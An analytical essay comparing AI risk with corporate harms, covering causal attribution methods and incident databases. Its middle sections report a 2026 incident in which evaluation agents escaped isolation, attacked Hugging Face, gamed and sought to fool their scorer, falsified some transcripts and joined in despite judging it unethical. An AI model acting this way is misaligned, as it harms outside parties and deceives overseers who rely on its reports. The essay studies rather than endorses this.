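Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies resemble AI, since companies, evolution and electoral politics all optimise for something, and a company can disregard what its employees know. Facebook's staff, for instance, know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this. However, he denied that the resemblance makes AI harmless. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build such a plant. He also disputed the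 history, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about AI before technology billionaires did.

Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism, and had used the fear of AI only to make capitalism's dangers vivid. One added that the two dangers are connected, because the organisations most likely to build very powerful AI are companies that put money first. The readers are right about Chiang's main subject, but he also suggested that fears of AI don't reflect a real threat, and his comparison between AI and companies doesn't support that. If companies do harm because they pursue a goal single-mindedly, a more capable optimiser with an equally narrow goal should do more harm.

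### Would the argument condemn companies too?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the comparison with corporations against the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity's future. She breaks that argument into three steps: such systems would probably have goals; those goals, fully pursued, would probably be disastrous for people; and systems with bad goals would take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

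Katja Grace tests the argument that AI could cause human extinction by applying it to companies. Companies also have goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. The argument must therefore rely on some further difference between AI and companies. Perhaps companies are safer because they consist of people, because they are not clever enough or because they don't pursue their goals consistently. Any of these could be true, but someone who relies on one of them has to state it and show that AI lacks the same restraint.

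In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky proposes some differences between the two. A company far surpasses its individual members when it can divide a task among them, so Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. It gains little on a task that doesn't divide well. For example, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves.

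Hiring more people doesn't help much with such tasks, as the figures used earlier for headlines show. If chess skill follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 randomly chosen people will on average be 3.24 standard deviations better than a typical person, and the best of 100,000 will be 4.38 better, so a company that grows a hundredfold gets only a somewhat better player. Computer programs aren't limited to the human range, and chess programs surpassed the best human players long ago.

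Yudkowsky also observes that outsiders can often see a better way for a company to reach its goals, which gives rivals and regulators an opening. A superintelligence, as he uses the word, would leave no such openings. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* similarly describes companies as superintelligent only in a limited sense. These are good reasons to fear a hypothetical superintelligence more than a company, but they don't establish that any existing AI system is more dangerous than a company.

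The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI needs a separate category of risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but only over decades, because organisations had to rebuild their work around them. They expect people to keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They also argue that businesses have their own reasons not to give a system an important job before it has proved reliable at less important ones.

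### When more of the same becomes different

Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, argues in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that AI does familiar things so much more quickly and widely that the results differ. This position falls between "nothing new" and "a new kind of danger". He uses "hack" for any clever exploitation of a system that its designers did not intend, including tax loopholes as well as break-ins. People have always looked for hacks, and accountants do so professionally. Schneier writes that computers change the speed, scale and scope of hacking, where scope means the range of systems exposed to it. In later work he added sophistication.

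Some of his examples involve no AI. High-frequency traders use programs that follow rules written by humans, but at a speed no human could match. In 2017 an American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal rules about equal treatment of internet traffic. Of these, 1.3 million came from a single template with a few words altered, and a quick check exposed them. In a later experiment, researchers used a language model to write and submit 1,000 comments on a proposal about Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme. Each comment was different, and officials accepted them as genuine until the researchers told them the truth. A simple program could already produce fake comments in bulk, but the language model varied them enough to make them hard to recognise as fakes.

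Schneier calls the overall change a difference in kind, though he admits that this may be "a bit of hyperbole". His best argument is that software could find loopholes faster than institutions can close them. Suppose a tax authority can close 20 loopholes a year. If accountants find 15 a year, no loophole stays open for long. If software doubles the number to 30, another ten remain open each year, and after a decade there are a hundred, even if the loopholes are no cleverer than before.

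The accountants could also push a system past this point by hiring enough people to double their output, but AI could do it much more cheaply and in many areas of law at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition about speed is similar, since revising a proxy protects people only if the revisions keep up with the optimiser.

Schneier expected fully autonomous AI attacks on computers to be years away, which was roughly correct. He also expected AI systems to cheat without understanding that they were cheating, but the best recent evidence suggests otherwise.

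### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Tens of thousands of agents took part, some using GPT-5.6 Sol and others an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got past both barriers and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

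OpenAI gave access to outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack.

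Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, but the agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they could produce the required answers without doing the work, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it, and some hoped to find clues in records stored at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that understanding the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing solutions.

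Words like "expected" and "hoped" describe the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may omit some of what produced their behaviour. The investigation lasted only six days and did not cover earlier incidents during training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

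This could be the familiar failure of optimising for a badly chosen target. The test rewarded passing, and some agents could pass only by cheating. Evolutionary search produced a similar result when one of GenProg's programs deleted the files containing the correct answers. OpenAI calls the agents' actions a byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluation. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

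But GenProg found its loopholes by breeding from the highest-scoring candidates over many rounds, and would have found nothing without that selection. An evaluation only records a score, and the agents already tended to pursue one when they arrived. They did so even though they had never seen the scorer and had partly imagined it. They guessed what it would check, planned around that guess and attacked another company to test it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot.

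The finding about the scorer is therefore compatible with both explanations. A bad target helps explain why the agents tried to deceive the scorer, since those that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. It explains much less well how they turned this into a campaign of several days against an outside company. A program that followed fixed rules would have failed at the same impossible task and stopped.

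The incident is also mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents got into Hugging Face through an ordinary weakness, using login details that users had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI also says that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Familiar controls would therefore probably have helped. But the agents first reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software, so OpenAI could not simply have installed a fix beforehand. The harm also occurred while OpenAI was still finding out what the research model could do, before any customer had decided whether to trust it with a job, so caution about deployment offered no protection.

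### No single property is unique

Most of the properties that people propose as distinctive of AI also occur in companies or in conventional software. They seldom occur together.

| Property | Companies and markets | Conventional software | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong search | Yes, for tasks that people can divide | Yes, within a narrow problem | Yes, for a growing range of tasks |
| Speed and easy copying | No | Yes | Yes |
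| Generality | Yes | No | Broad but uneven |
| Runs without staff who could object | No | Yes, once started | Yes, once started |
| Hard to understand from outside | Often, through secrecy | Sometimes, through complexity | Yes, although agents may write down their reasoning |
| Goals that nobody specified | Often | No | Sometimes |

Companies are slow and need people, while conventional software is fast and needs few people but can't handle situations its programmers didn't foresee. An AI agent can have much of a company's flexibility and still copy itself, or be copied by others, like software.

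The Hugging Face attack shows how closely a group of agents can resemble a company. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks, and others divided these up and passed them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had worked on something that came from this coordinator. The agents set rules for using shared equipment, duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict. Together they reached milestones that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability would not have reached, even over a long run. Yudkowsky's point about divisible tasks therefore applies to AI as well, since a group of agents can gain from dividing work as Boeing does.

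These agents are more general than a worm or a fuzzer, which could not have done any of this. In May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. No conventional program would do that unless a programmer had thought of it first. But generality doesn't distinguish AI from companies. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations already have preferences and a great deal of optimising power, especially if their computers count as part of them. It also mentions Luke Muehlhauser's objection that organisations are less versatile than humans. Present AI agents are also less versatile than humans in many kinds of work, so companies are probably still more general than AI.

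It is also uncertain how hard AI systems will pursue their goals. Grace distinguishes a system that seizes every opportunity to reach a goal from one that only tends towards it. The second kind might keep a house tidy through a set of reflexes, without searching for new ways to do so. She expects buyers to prefer something closer to this kind, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

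Developers have a reason to want persistence, though, because an agent that gives up easily is of little use. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. On 8 May an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the documents it needed because it had no internet access. It reasoned about the problem for a long time and eventually tried to break through the restriction. The incident doesn't refute Grace's prediction about the market, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, but it suggests that making agents predictable will take deliberate effort.

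### Copies instead of colleagues

A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find people who each took more than twenty years to grow up and qualify. A developer that has trained a model can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the computers. Conventional software can also multiply quickly, as the Slammer worm did when it spread across the internet within minutes. But every copy of Slammer did the same thing, whereas copies of an agent can adapt to different tasks and share what they learn. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of the first message.

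Copying also reduces the variety of judgement inside an organisation. Suppose that ten employees know about a fraud and that each, independently, has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If ten copies of one model always reach the same decision, the chance is only 10%. Real employees influence each other, so 65% is too optimistic for a company with a strong culture of silence. Copies of a model don't always agree, because their circumstances differ and their outputs are partly random. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face because it judged the activity malicious, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined in.

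Schneier considers it an important safeguard that companies are made up of people, who worry about their reputation and about punishment, have limited time, and have conflicting impulses. Stross was less hopeful. In his account, a company keeps an employee only while that person does the job more efficiently than software, and it can replace anyone, including the chief executive.

Two cases give Stross some support, because they suggest that very few people in an organisation may refuse to take part in wrongdoing, even when many could. Engineers at Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled a car's exhaust only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to Schneier, the company got away with this for more than ten years, until scientists at West Virginia University, rather than employees, exposed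 it. Some Robodebt officials knew that the scheme lacked a legal basis and kept quiet.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents in the July incident realised that the attack was unethical and outside the limits of their task. They joined because they believed that the group's research into cheating would be broadly useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Chiang criticised hypothetical AIs for lacking the insight to question what they were doing. These agents did question it and still carried on, much like the managers he described, who have the insight but no reward for using it.

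Human supervision failed here too. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to the same kind of evaluation and to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. They shut down the affected system on 5 July, after the agents' activity overloaded it, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later. Human involvement is therefore a less dependable safeguard than people usually assume when they compare companies with AI, although a company can't easily remove it while it needs its staff.

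### Can anyone see what it is doing?

Opacity is often described as a problem peculiar to AI. A neural network computes its results using millions or billions of numbers, and reading those numbers doesn't reveal why it produced a particular result. Schneier's example is Deep Patient, a system trained on the health records of about 700,000 people. It was surprisingly good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find very difficult to predict, but its predictions came with no explanation.

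Conventional software can be hard to understand too, which is one reason the Volkswagen fraud lasted so long. Companies can also hide things deliberately. Australia needed a Royal Commission, with the power to summon witnesses, to find out why officials persisted with Robodebt.

Language-model agents are in one respect easier to investigate than people, because they write out much of their reasoning as they work, while employees who plan a fraud seldom leave such a candid record. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand complete transcripts, which often included explicit statements of intent to trick the scorer.

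But these records aren't fully reliable. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agent's actions. The falsifications were minor, and the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, which one of them speculated nobody was recording. Future models may write less candidly if they learn to expect readers, which would matter because OpenAI plans to rely more on monitoring this reasoning. For now, these agents are more opaque than a simple program, but not obviously more opaque than a company.

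### Goals that nobody chose

A conventional program does only what its programmers wrote, even when that isn't what they meant, but training can give an AI system tendencies that no one wrote. Williams and colleagues' chatbots, for example, learned to treat susceptible users differently without being instructed to look for them.

Companies have this problem too. Stross's distinction between overt and implicit goals is an example, since the founders of a brewery may care about beer and still end up running an organisation that puts revenue first. Departments protect their budgets, and officials try to please ministers. Markets even produce results that no participant wanted, such as the high prices that can follow when one shop's software copies another's.

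Developers can train such a tendency into a system by accident and then copy that system thousands of times, which may be a new risk. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was trained during a period when agents had a message board and internet access that OpenAI never intended to give them. If using these helped agents score well, training would have reinforced their use. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that it was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

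That account is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Without such work, it is hard to tell whether the misbehaviour came from a goal acquired in training or from a sensible inference about an impossible task.

Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to give the others information. This counts against the simplest version of the bad-target explanation, because an agent concerned only with its own score would not do that. The sacrifice was often small, since the agents who organised these experiments looked for others with little of their allowance left, and told one that it had no score to lose. Even so, helping other agents was not part of the assignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road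 ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is true, but it is less clear that the actions were misaligned with the scores.

Grace gives a reason not to generalise too far from cases like this. Systems that learn from many examples often come close to what their developers wanted. Programs that generate pictures of faces, for instance, hardly ever leave out the nose. If AI systems learned human values that accurately, the remaining errors might be no larger than the differences between people's values.

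The July figures don't show whether she is right. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents ever used the message board, but many of the rest may never have found it, and nearly all of those on it at the critical time took part in the attack. Faces are also easier to check than conduct, because a developer can see a missing nose at once but can't see a tendency to join other agents in cheating until there are other agents to join.

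### Institutions that no longer need people

The argument that companies are safer than AI because they are made up of people depends on companies staying that way. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) discusses the extreme alternative, in which companies automate themselves entirely, not just their factories. Such an economy might keep growing without people, like a strategy game in which the player mines resources to conquer territory that yields more resources.

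In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this concern into a detailed argument that doesn't require any AI system to rebel or deceive its owner. They first explain why large institutions serve people as well as they do. Votes, laws and customers' choices are part of the reason, but institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can refuse to cooperate, so institutions have to take some account of what they want.

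AI makes companies and governments less dependent on people wherever it does the same work more cheaply. Each company has a reason to switch to AI, because a rival that switches first can undercut it. As people earn a smaller share of income, they have less influence as customers, and governments that collect less of their revenue from workers have less reason to listen to them. These effects can reinforce each other, because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and a government under that influence is less likely to protect the workers who remain. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually lose control for good, without any single moment when someone could have noticed and stopped it.

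When AI does most of a company's work, employees have less power to restrain the company by refusing to work. If employees do all the work, a month's strike stops a month's output. If AI does 95% of it and the employees can't interrupt the AI, the same strike stops only 5% of that output. The employees may be just as willing to refuse and just as united as before, but the company can now ignore them. Its objective is still profit, so the harm comes from losing something that used to restrain the company.

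This is the clearest case in which AI matters even if everything Stross and Chiang say about companies is true. The worse companies are, the more it matters that they lose this restraint.

The argument is a forecast, and there are several reasons to doubt it. People who lose their jobs would keep their legal right to vote, and they could own shares in automated companies or receive some income funded by taxes. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there would be time to arrange this. Employees often failed to restrain their organisations anyway. Political scientists have studied a partial parallel in countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing their citizens. Some find that this makes governments less accountable, while others think the effect is weak or comes from other features of those countries.

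AI systems might also take over employees' role in restraining companies, by refusing harmful instructions or reporting them. The agent that declined to attack Hugging Face shows this can happen. But employees bring their own consciences to the job, whereas a company can choose its AI system and replace one that refuses too often. Unless customers demand or the law requires a system that sometimes refuses, most companies would have little reason to pay for one.

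## How can the effect of the AI be separated from the effect of the objective?

When automation leaves employees unable to block a company's harmful plan, the harm depends on both the AI and the pursuit of profit. Removing either would prevent it, so neither is the sole cause.

### Causes that need each other

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem because most diseases need several conditions at once. *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes in medicine, describes a general model that Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976. In this model, a sufficient cause is a combination of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome, and each condition is a component cause. If any component is missing, the combination no longer produces the outcome. Epidemiologists draw each combination as a pie with one slice per component.

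*The causal pie model* retells Rothman's example of the lights in a house, which need a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The lights go out if any of the five is missing, so each is 100% responsible, and the total is 500%. The total can exceed 100% because each percentage separately describes what would happen without one component.

Different combinations of causes can produce the same outcome. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of tuberculosis. Every combination that produces the disease includes the bacterium, which is never sufficient alone, but only some include overcrowding or alcohol. Clickbait can come from at least two combinations. One consists of a click target, writers who are willing to exaggerate and editors who let the winning headline through. In the other, a language model trained on clicks replaces the writers, but the click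 target is still one of the causes.

In these terms, the weak claim is that at least one pie for the hazard contains no AI. The strong claim is that taking AI out of the other pies would make little difference, for instance because an AI-free pie would usually produce the harm anyway. Listing the pies can settle the weak claim, but settling the strong claim also requires knowing how often each pie is complete.

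### A two-by-two comparison

Suppose an online shop sells subscriptions. It may or may not judge its staff by how many they sell, and customers deal with either a fixed web page or a chatbot. The harm score is the number of customers per 1,000 who pay for something they didn't want. All the figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without metric pressure | 10 | 12 | 2 |
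| With metric pressure | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Added by metric pressure | 20 | 48 | |

The AI adds 2 to the harm in a shop without metric pressure and 30 in a shop with it, so both figures are correct answers to the question of how much harm the AI does. The interaction is the harm that appears only when both causes are present:

60 − 30 − 12 + 10 = 28.

Removing the AI prevents 30 of the 60 cases (50%) and removing the metric pressure prevents 48 (80%), so the two shares add up to 130%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes the same difficulty in public health and avoids it by giving weights to combinations of causes ("pies") instead of single causes. A simple version for the shop would divide the 60 cases into 10 that need neither cause, 20 that need only the metric pressure, 2 that need only the AI and 28 that need both. These groups add up to 60 because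 the cases that need both causes are counted only once, in their own group.

This division assumes that neither cause ever protects a customer. If the chatbot misled five people and cleared up a misunderstanding for three others, the table would show only the difference of two. The counts also don't show how the harm comes about, because, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out, several mechanisms can often explain the same effect. The chatbot might press every customer a little harder, or identify a few susceptible ones and press only them, and these would call for different safeguards.

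The interaction also depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. If the shop with both causes had a score of 36 instead of 60, the chatbot would raise harm by 20% in either kind of shop, and someone comparing ratios would find no interaction. But it would harm six more customers per 1,000 in one kind of shop and two more in the other. When each unit is a person, differences are usually the better guide. *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* uses them in an index that compares the excess risk from a full combination with the excess from its incomplete parts. With the original score of 60, the index is 50/22, or about 2.3. A value above 1 means the combination adds more harm than its parts.

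### Dividing the added harm

People who want one figure for each cause can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It introduces the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each adds. If the metric pressure comes first it adds 20, and if it comes second it adds 48. The AI adds 2 or 30. The shares are therefore

metric pressure: (20 + 48)/2 = 34

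AI: (2 + 30)/2 = 16.

Together, the AI and the objective account for the 50-point rise in harm, from 10 to 60. With two causes, the method gives each one the effect it has alone plus half of their interaction.

The even split is an assumption, since nothing in the shop shows that half of the 28 belongs to the AI. If the shop had chased sales for years and then bought the chatbot, it would be just as reasonable to attribute 20 to the metric pressure and 30 to the AI. The result also depends on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose the metric pressure consists of a sales target and a bonus for meeting it, and neither has any effect without the other. Listing them separately reduces the AI's share from 16 to 11.3, although nothing in the shop has changed.

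The Shapley shares are also a poor guide to remedies. Removing the AI prevents 30 cases and removing the metric pressure prevents 48, but their Shapley shares are only 16 and 34. Suppose replacing the chatbot would cost $10,000 and giving up the sales target $20,000. For each $1,000, the shop would prevent 3 cases by replacing the chatbot and 2.4 by giving up the target, so the chatbot is the better place to start. Dividing the Shapley shares by the same costs gives 1.6 for the chatbot and 1.7 for the target, which would wrongly make giving up the target look better. If the shop has already given up the target, replacing the chatbot prevents only 2 more cases.

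*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who saw a more modest use for Shapley values. Risk models often rely on experts' estimates, and Shapley values can show whether a model's inputs keep the same order of importance when those estimates change. A stable order makes the model more coherent, but not necessarily correct.

### Replacing one part at a time

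Two tests can provide real figures for such a table. The first replaces the AI with people or fixed rules and keeps the objective, which in the shop would lower the harm score from 60 to 30. The second changes the objective and keeps the AI, which would lower the score from 60 to 12. Measuring the interaction between the AI and the objective requires all four combinations, and most experiments include only some of them. *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, had no group of human copywriters.

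A full test for headlines could give the same 500 articles to writers asked for accurate headlines, writers paid per click, a model asked for accurate headlines and a model trained on clicks. People who have read the articles would then judge which headlines were misleading, without knowing who or what wrote them.

The result would depend on what the researchers held equal. If every group writes one headline per article, the test compares how misleading the headlines are, which isolates the model's own tendencies. If every group has the same budget, the model can produce many more drafts, so the most clicked one will tend to be more extreme. This version is closer to what a publisher would experience, because low cost is part of what AI adds.

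The AI also has to be compared with a serious substitute. Comparing a learned feed with a random order would attribute every effect of ranking to AI, including effects that a simple count of likes could produce. The effect of a ranking rule also depends on the platform. In the simulation that tested two ranking rules on each of four kinds of platform, ranking by number of reshares was disastrous on one platform and slightly helpful on two others.

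Sometimes it is impossible to change the AI without changing the objective. If a feed ranks posts by past views instead of by a prediction of how long each user will watch, it is now optimised for general popularity. AI with no objective is equally hard to find, because training itself optimises for one. "Without metric pressure" can therefore only mean without one particular pressure, such as clicks or sales. The comparison works better for a chatbot that a shop can switch on and off than for a feed built entirely around predictions.

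### Why field data can mislead

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't is easier than running an experiment, but companies choose whether to adopt AI. Those already trying to raise a metric have more reason to buy software that raises it. Their pursuit of the metric is then a confounder, meaning that it influences both the adoption of AI and the harm.

Suppose that 100 shops are under metric pressure and 100 are not, with the harm scores in the table above. Eighty of the first group adopt the chatbot, but only 20 of the second. The average harm score is

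(80 × 60 + 20 × 12)/100 = 50.4

among the adopters and

(20 × 30 + 80 × 10)/100 = 14

among the rest. The gap of 36.4 is larger than the AI's effect in either kind of shop, and more than twice its average effect of 16 across all 200. Even if the chatbot had no effect whatever, the adopters would still look worse by 12 points.

Comparing only shops under the same pressure would solve the problem if anyone could measure that pressure well, but companies seldom publish their internal targets. Holding the pressure constant can also hide part of the AI's effect, because the chatbot may help create the pressure by making sales so easy to track that managers start setting targets.

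The timing of adoption can help separate the two effects. In Wack and colleagues' before-and-after study of a propaganda site, the operators' aims probably changed less than their method did. Among the German petrol stations, margins did not rise where only one of two rivals had bought pricing software, although a stronger interest in profit should have raised them there too. Neither comparison excludes every other explanation. A company could get stronger evidence by running an experiment twice, once while pursuing the metric and once while not, and switching the AI on for a random half of its customers each time.

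### Fault trees

When an experiment is impractical or unethical, analysts can map how the harm might happen, for example with a fault tree, which starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes. An event above an AND gate happens only if every branch below it occurs, while an OR gate needs only one. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear power stations.

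The tree below is for a false story that misleads many voters. The percentages are invented and give the chance of each event during one election.

```
Many voters believe a false story
└─ AND
   ├─ Someone produces a convincing story
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ with a paid writer (30%)
   │     └─ with a generative model (60%)
   ├─ The story reaches many voters
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ through a feed that counts reshares (10%)
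   │     ├─ through a feed with a learned ranker (20%)
   │     └─ through a well-known person (10%)
   └─ No correction reaches them in time (50%)
```

A minimal cut set is a combination of events, none of which could be left out, that produces the event at the top of the tree, much like one of Rothman's pies. This tree has six, and two of them contain no AI, which is enough for the weak claim. Each of those two consists of a paid writer, no correction, and either the feed that counts reshares or the well-known person.

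If the events are independent, the chance of the whole outcome is 0.72 × 0.352 × 0.5, or 12.7%. It falls to 5.3% without the generative model, 6.8% without the learned ranker and 2.9% without either. AI therefore makes the outcome more than four times as likely, though the outcome can happen without it. Every cut set includes the missing correction, so a reliable correction would prevent the outcome whoever wrote the story.

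Independence is a convenient assumption. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models make it, although it is rarely justified. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. In the election example, the platform's objective links several branches. A platform that earns money from viewing time has a reason to promote a sensational story and little reason to correct it quickly. The chances of promotion and of a slow correction would then rise together, but the tree has no box for the objective that raises both.

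An analyst who thought of the objective could include it in the analysis. Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others, can represent a shared cause directly. But standard ones can't contain loops, and an engagement feed has one because users' clicks change what the feed shows, which then affects what they click.

### Hazards in which nothing fails

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in the way people, organisations and software control one another. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then diagram the controllers, which may be people, organisations or algorithms, and what each one controls. Next they look for unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists the possibilities: the controller fails to act,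 acts incorrectly, acts at the wrong time or acts for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might happen.

Applied to a platform that spreads the false election story, the method might produce this table.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | The feed team's target | Viewing time and revenue | Demand more viewing time with no limit on false stories |
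| Feed team | The ranking rule | Short tests of viewing time | Release a rule that promotes false stories |
| Ranking software | The order of posts | Clicks and reshares | Keep promoting a story after fact-checkers reject it |
| Moderators | Labels and removals | Users' complaints | Label a story after most readers have seen it |

The software ranks posts as its designers intended, and the feed team meets its target. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. The hazards in the table come from an incentive that leaves out accuracy and from missing feedback, because the fact-checkers' verdicts never reach the ranking software or the team's tests. Supplying those verdicts would be an obvious remedy, but someone looking for faulty parts could easily miss it.

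All four rows could apply to a feed that only counts reshares. To find what AI adds, an analyst can try the replacement test on each row. A learned ranker makes the problem in the second row harder to fix, because the team may not be able to work out why the software favours a particular story. A generative model makes the problem in the fourth row worse if a propagandist can use it to reword a story faster than moderators can label the new versions.

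STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and its results depend on the losses analysts list at the start. A company that listed only lost revenue might find nothing wrong with the executives' target. STPA's use on the most advanced AI systems is also recent, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

There is still no standard method for separating the two effects. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk, and they warn that groups using different kinds will have trouble comparing their results. Their report focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, so the methods it covers are still less tested on disinformation. But they point out that two models can give different estimates of the damage and still rank the remedies in the same order. That order may be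 enough for someone choosing between changing the objective and changing the AI.

### How incident databases record causes

Databases of past incidents could supply evidence for such models, but most were not designed to compare an AI with its objective. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's (2026) *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, editors accept an event if the harm probably would not have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. They then fill in four core fields: who developed the system, who used it, who was harmed and which systems played a part. No field records the objective or what people or fixed rules would have done instead. Editors could mention these in an optional note, but notes are hard to count or compare.

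The entry rule resembles the first replacement test, except that editors apply it by judgement and keep only the events that pass. The database therefore has no AI-free cases for comparison, and recording more incidents under the same rule wouldn't add any. For example, it could include the online shops that misled customers with a chatbot, but not those that did so with a fixed page.

In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) use a similar rule. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must depend on its behaviour. They exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after maintenance, but include the 2018 collision in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, because its AI had trouble recognising jaywalkers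 as pedestrians.

CSET's rule also covers harm that would not have happened if the AI had behaved differently. This is easier to satisfy than a replacement test. If a learned ranker orders posts exactly as a simple count would, different behaviour might have prevented the harm, but replacing the ranker with the count would not. Even so, AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show that only 59 of the 82 annotated incidents in information and communication met CSET's definition of AI harm. The other 23 lacked at least one of its elements, such as an identifiable victim or a direct link to the AI's behaviour.

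*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) classifies incidents by the AI system's goal, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. The goal is the system's task, such as recognising faces, rather than the sales or clicks its owner wants. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) acknowledges that this focus on technical failure is in tension with the database's inclusion of harm from AI that worked properly. For example, a ranker that maximises clicks as intended has no technical failure to record.

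The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies the causes of AI risks by entity, intent and timing. In the version that the AI Incident Database applies to incidents, the entity is the main cause, which can be AI, human or other. But when two causes are both necessary, there may be no main one. An editor classifying a misleading headline could attribute it to the AI that wrote it or to the person who chose clicks as training data, and the classification would not show that both were necessary.

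In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, the proportion of incidents attributed to humans rather than AI rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't show that AI was becoming less important, because systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reported incidents, and a fraud that relied on a cloned voice would probably still be attributed to a human. The classifications also call for caution because a language model produces them. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up across many events. Optimising for a metric often causes harm of this kind, through thousands of slightly misleading pages that nobody reports.

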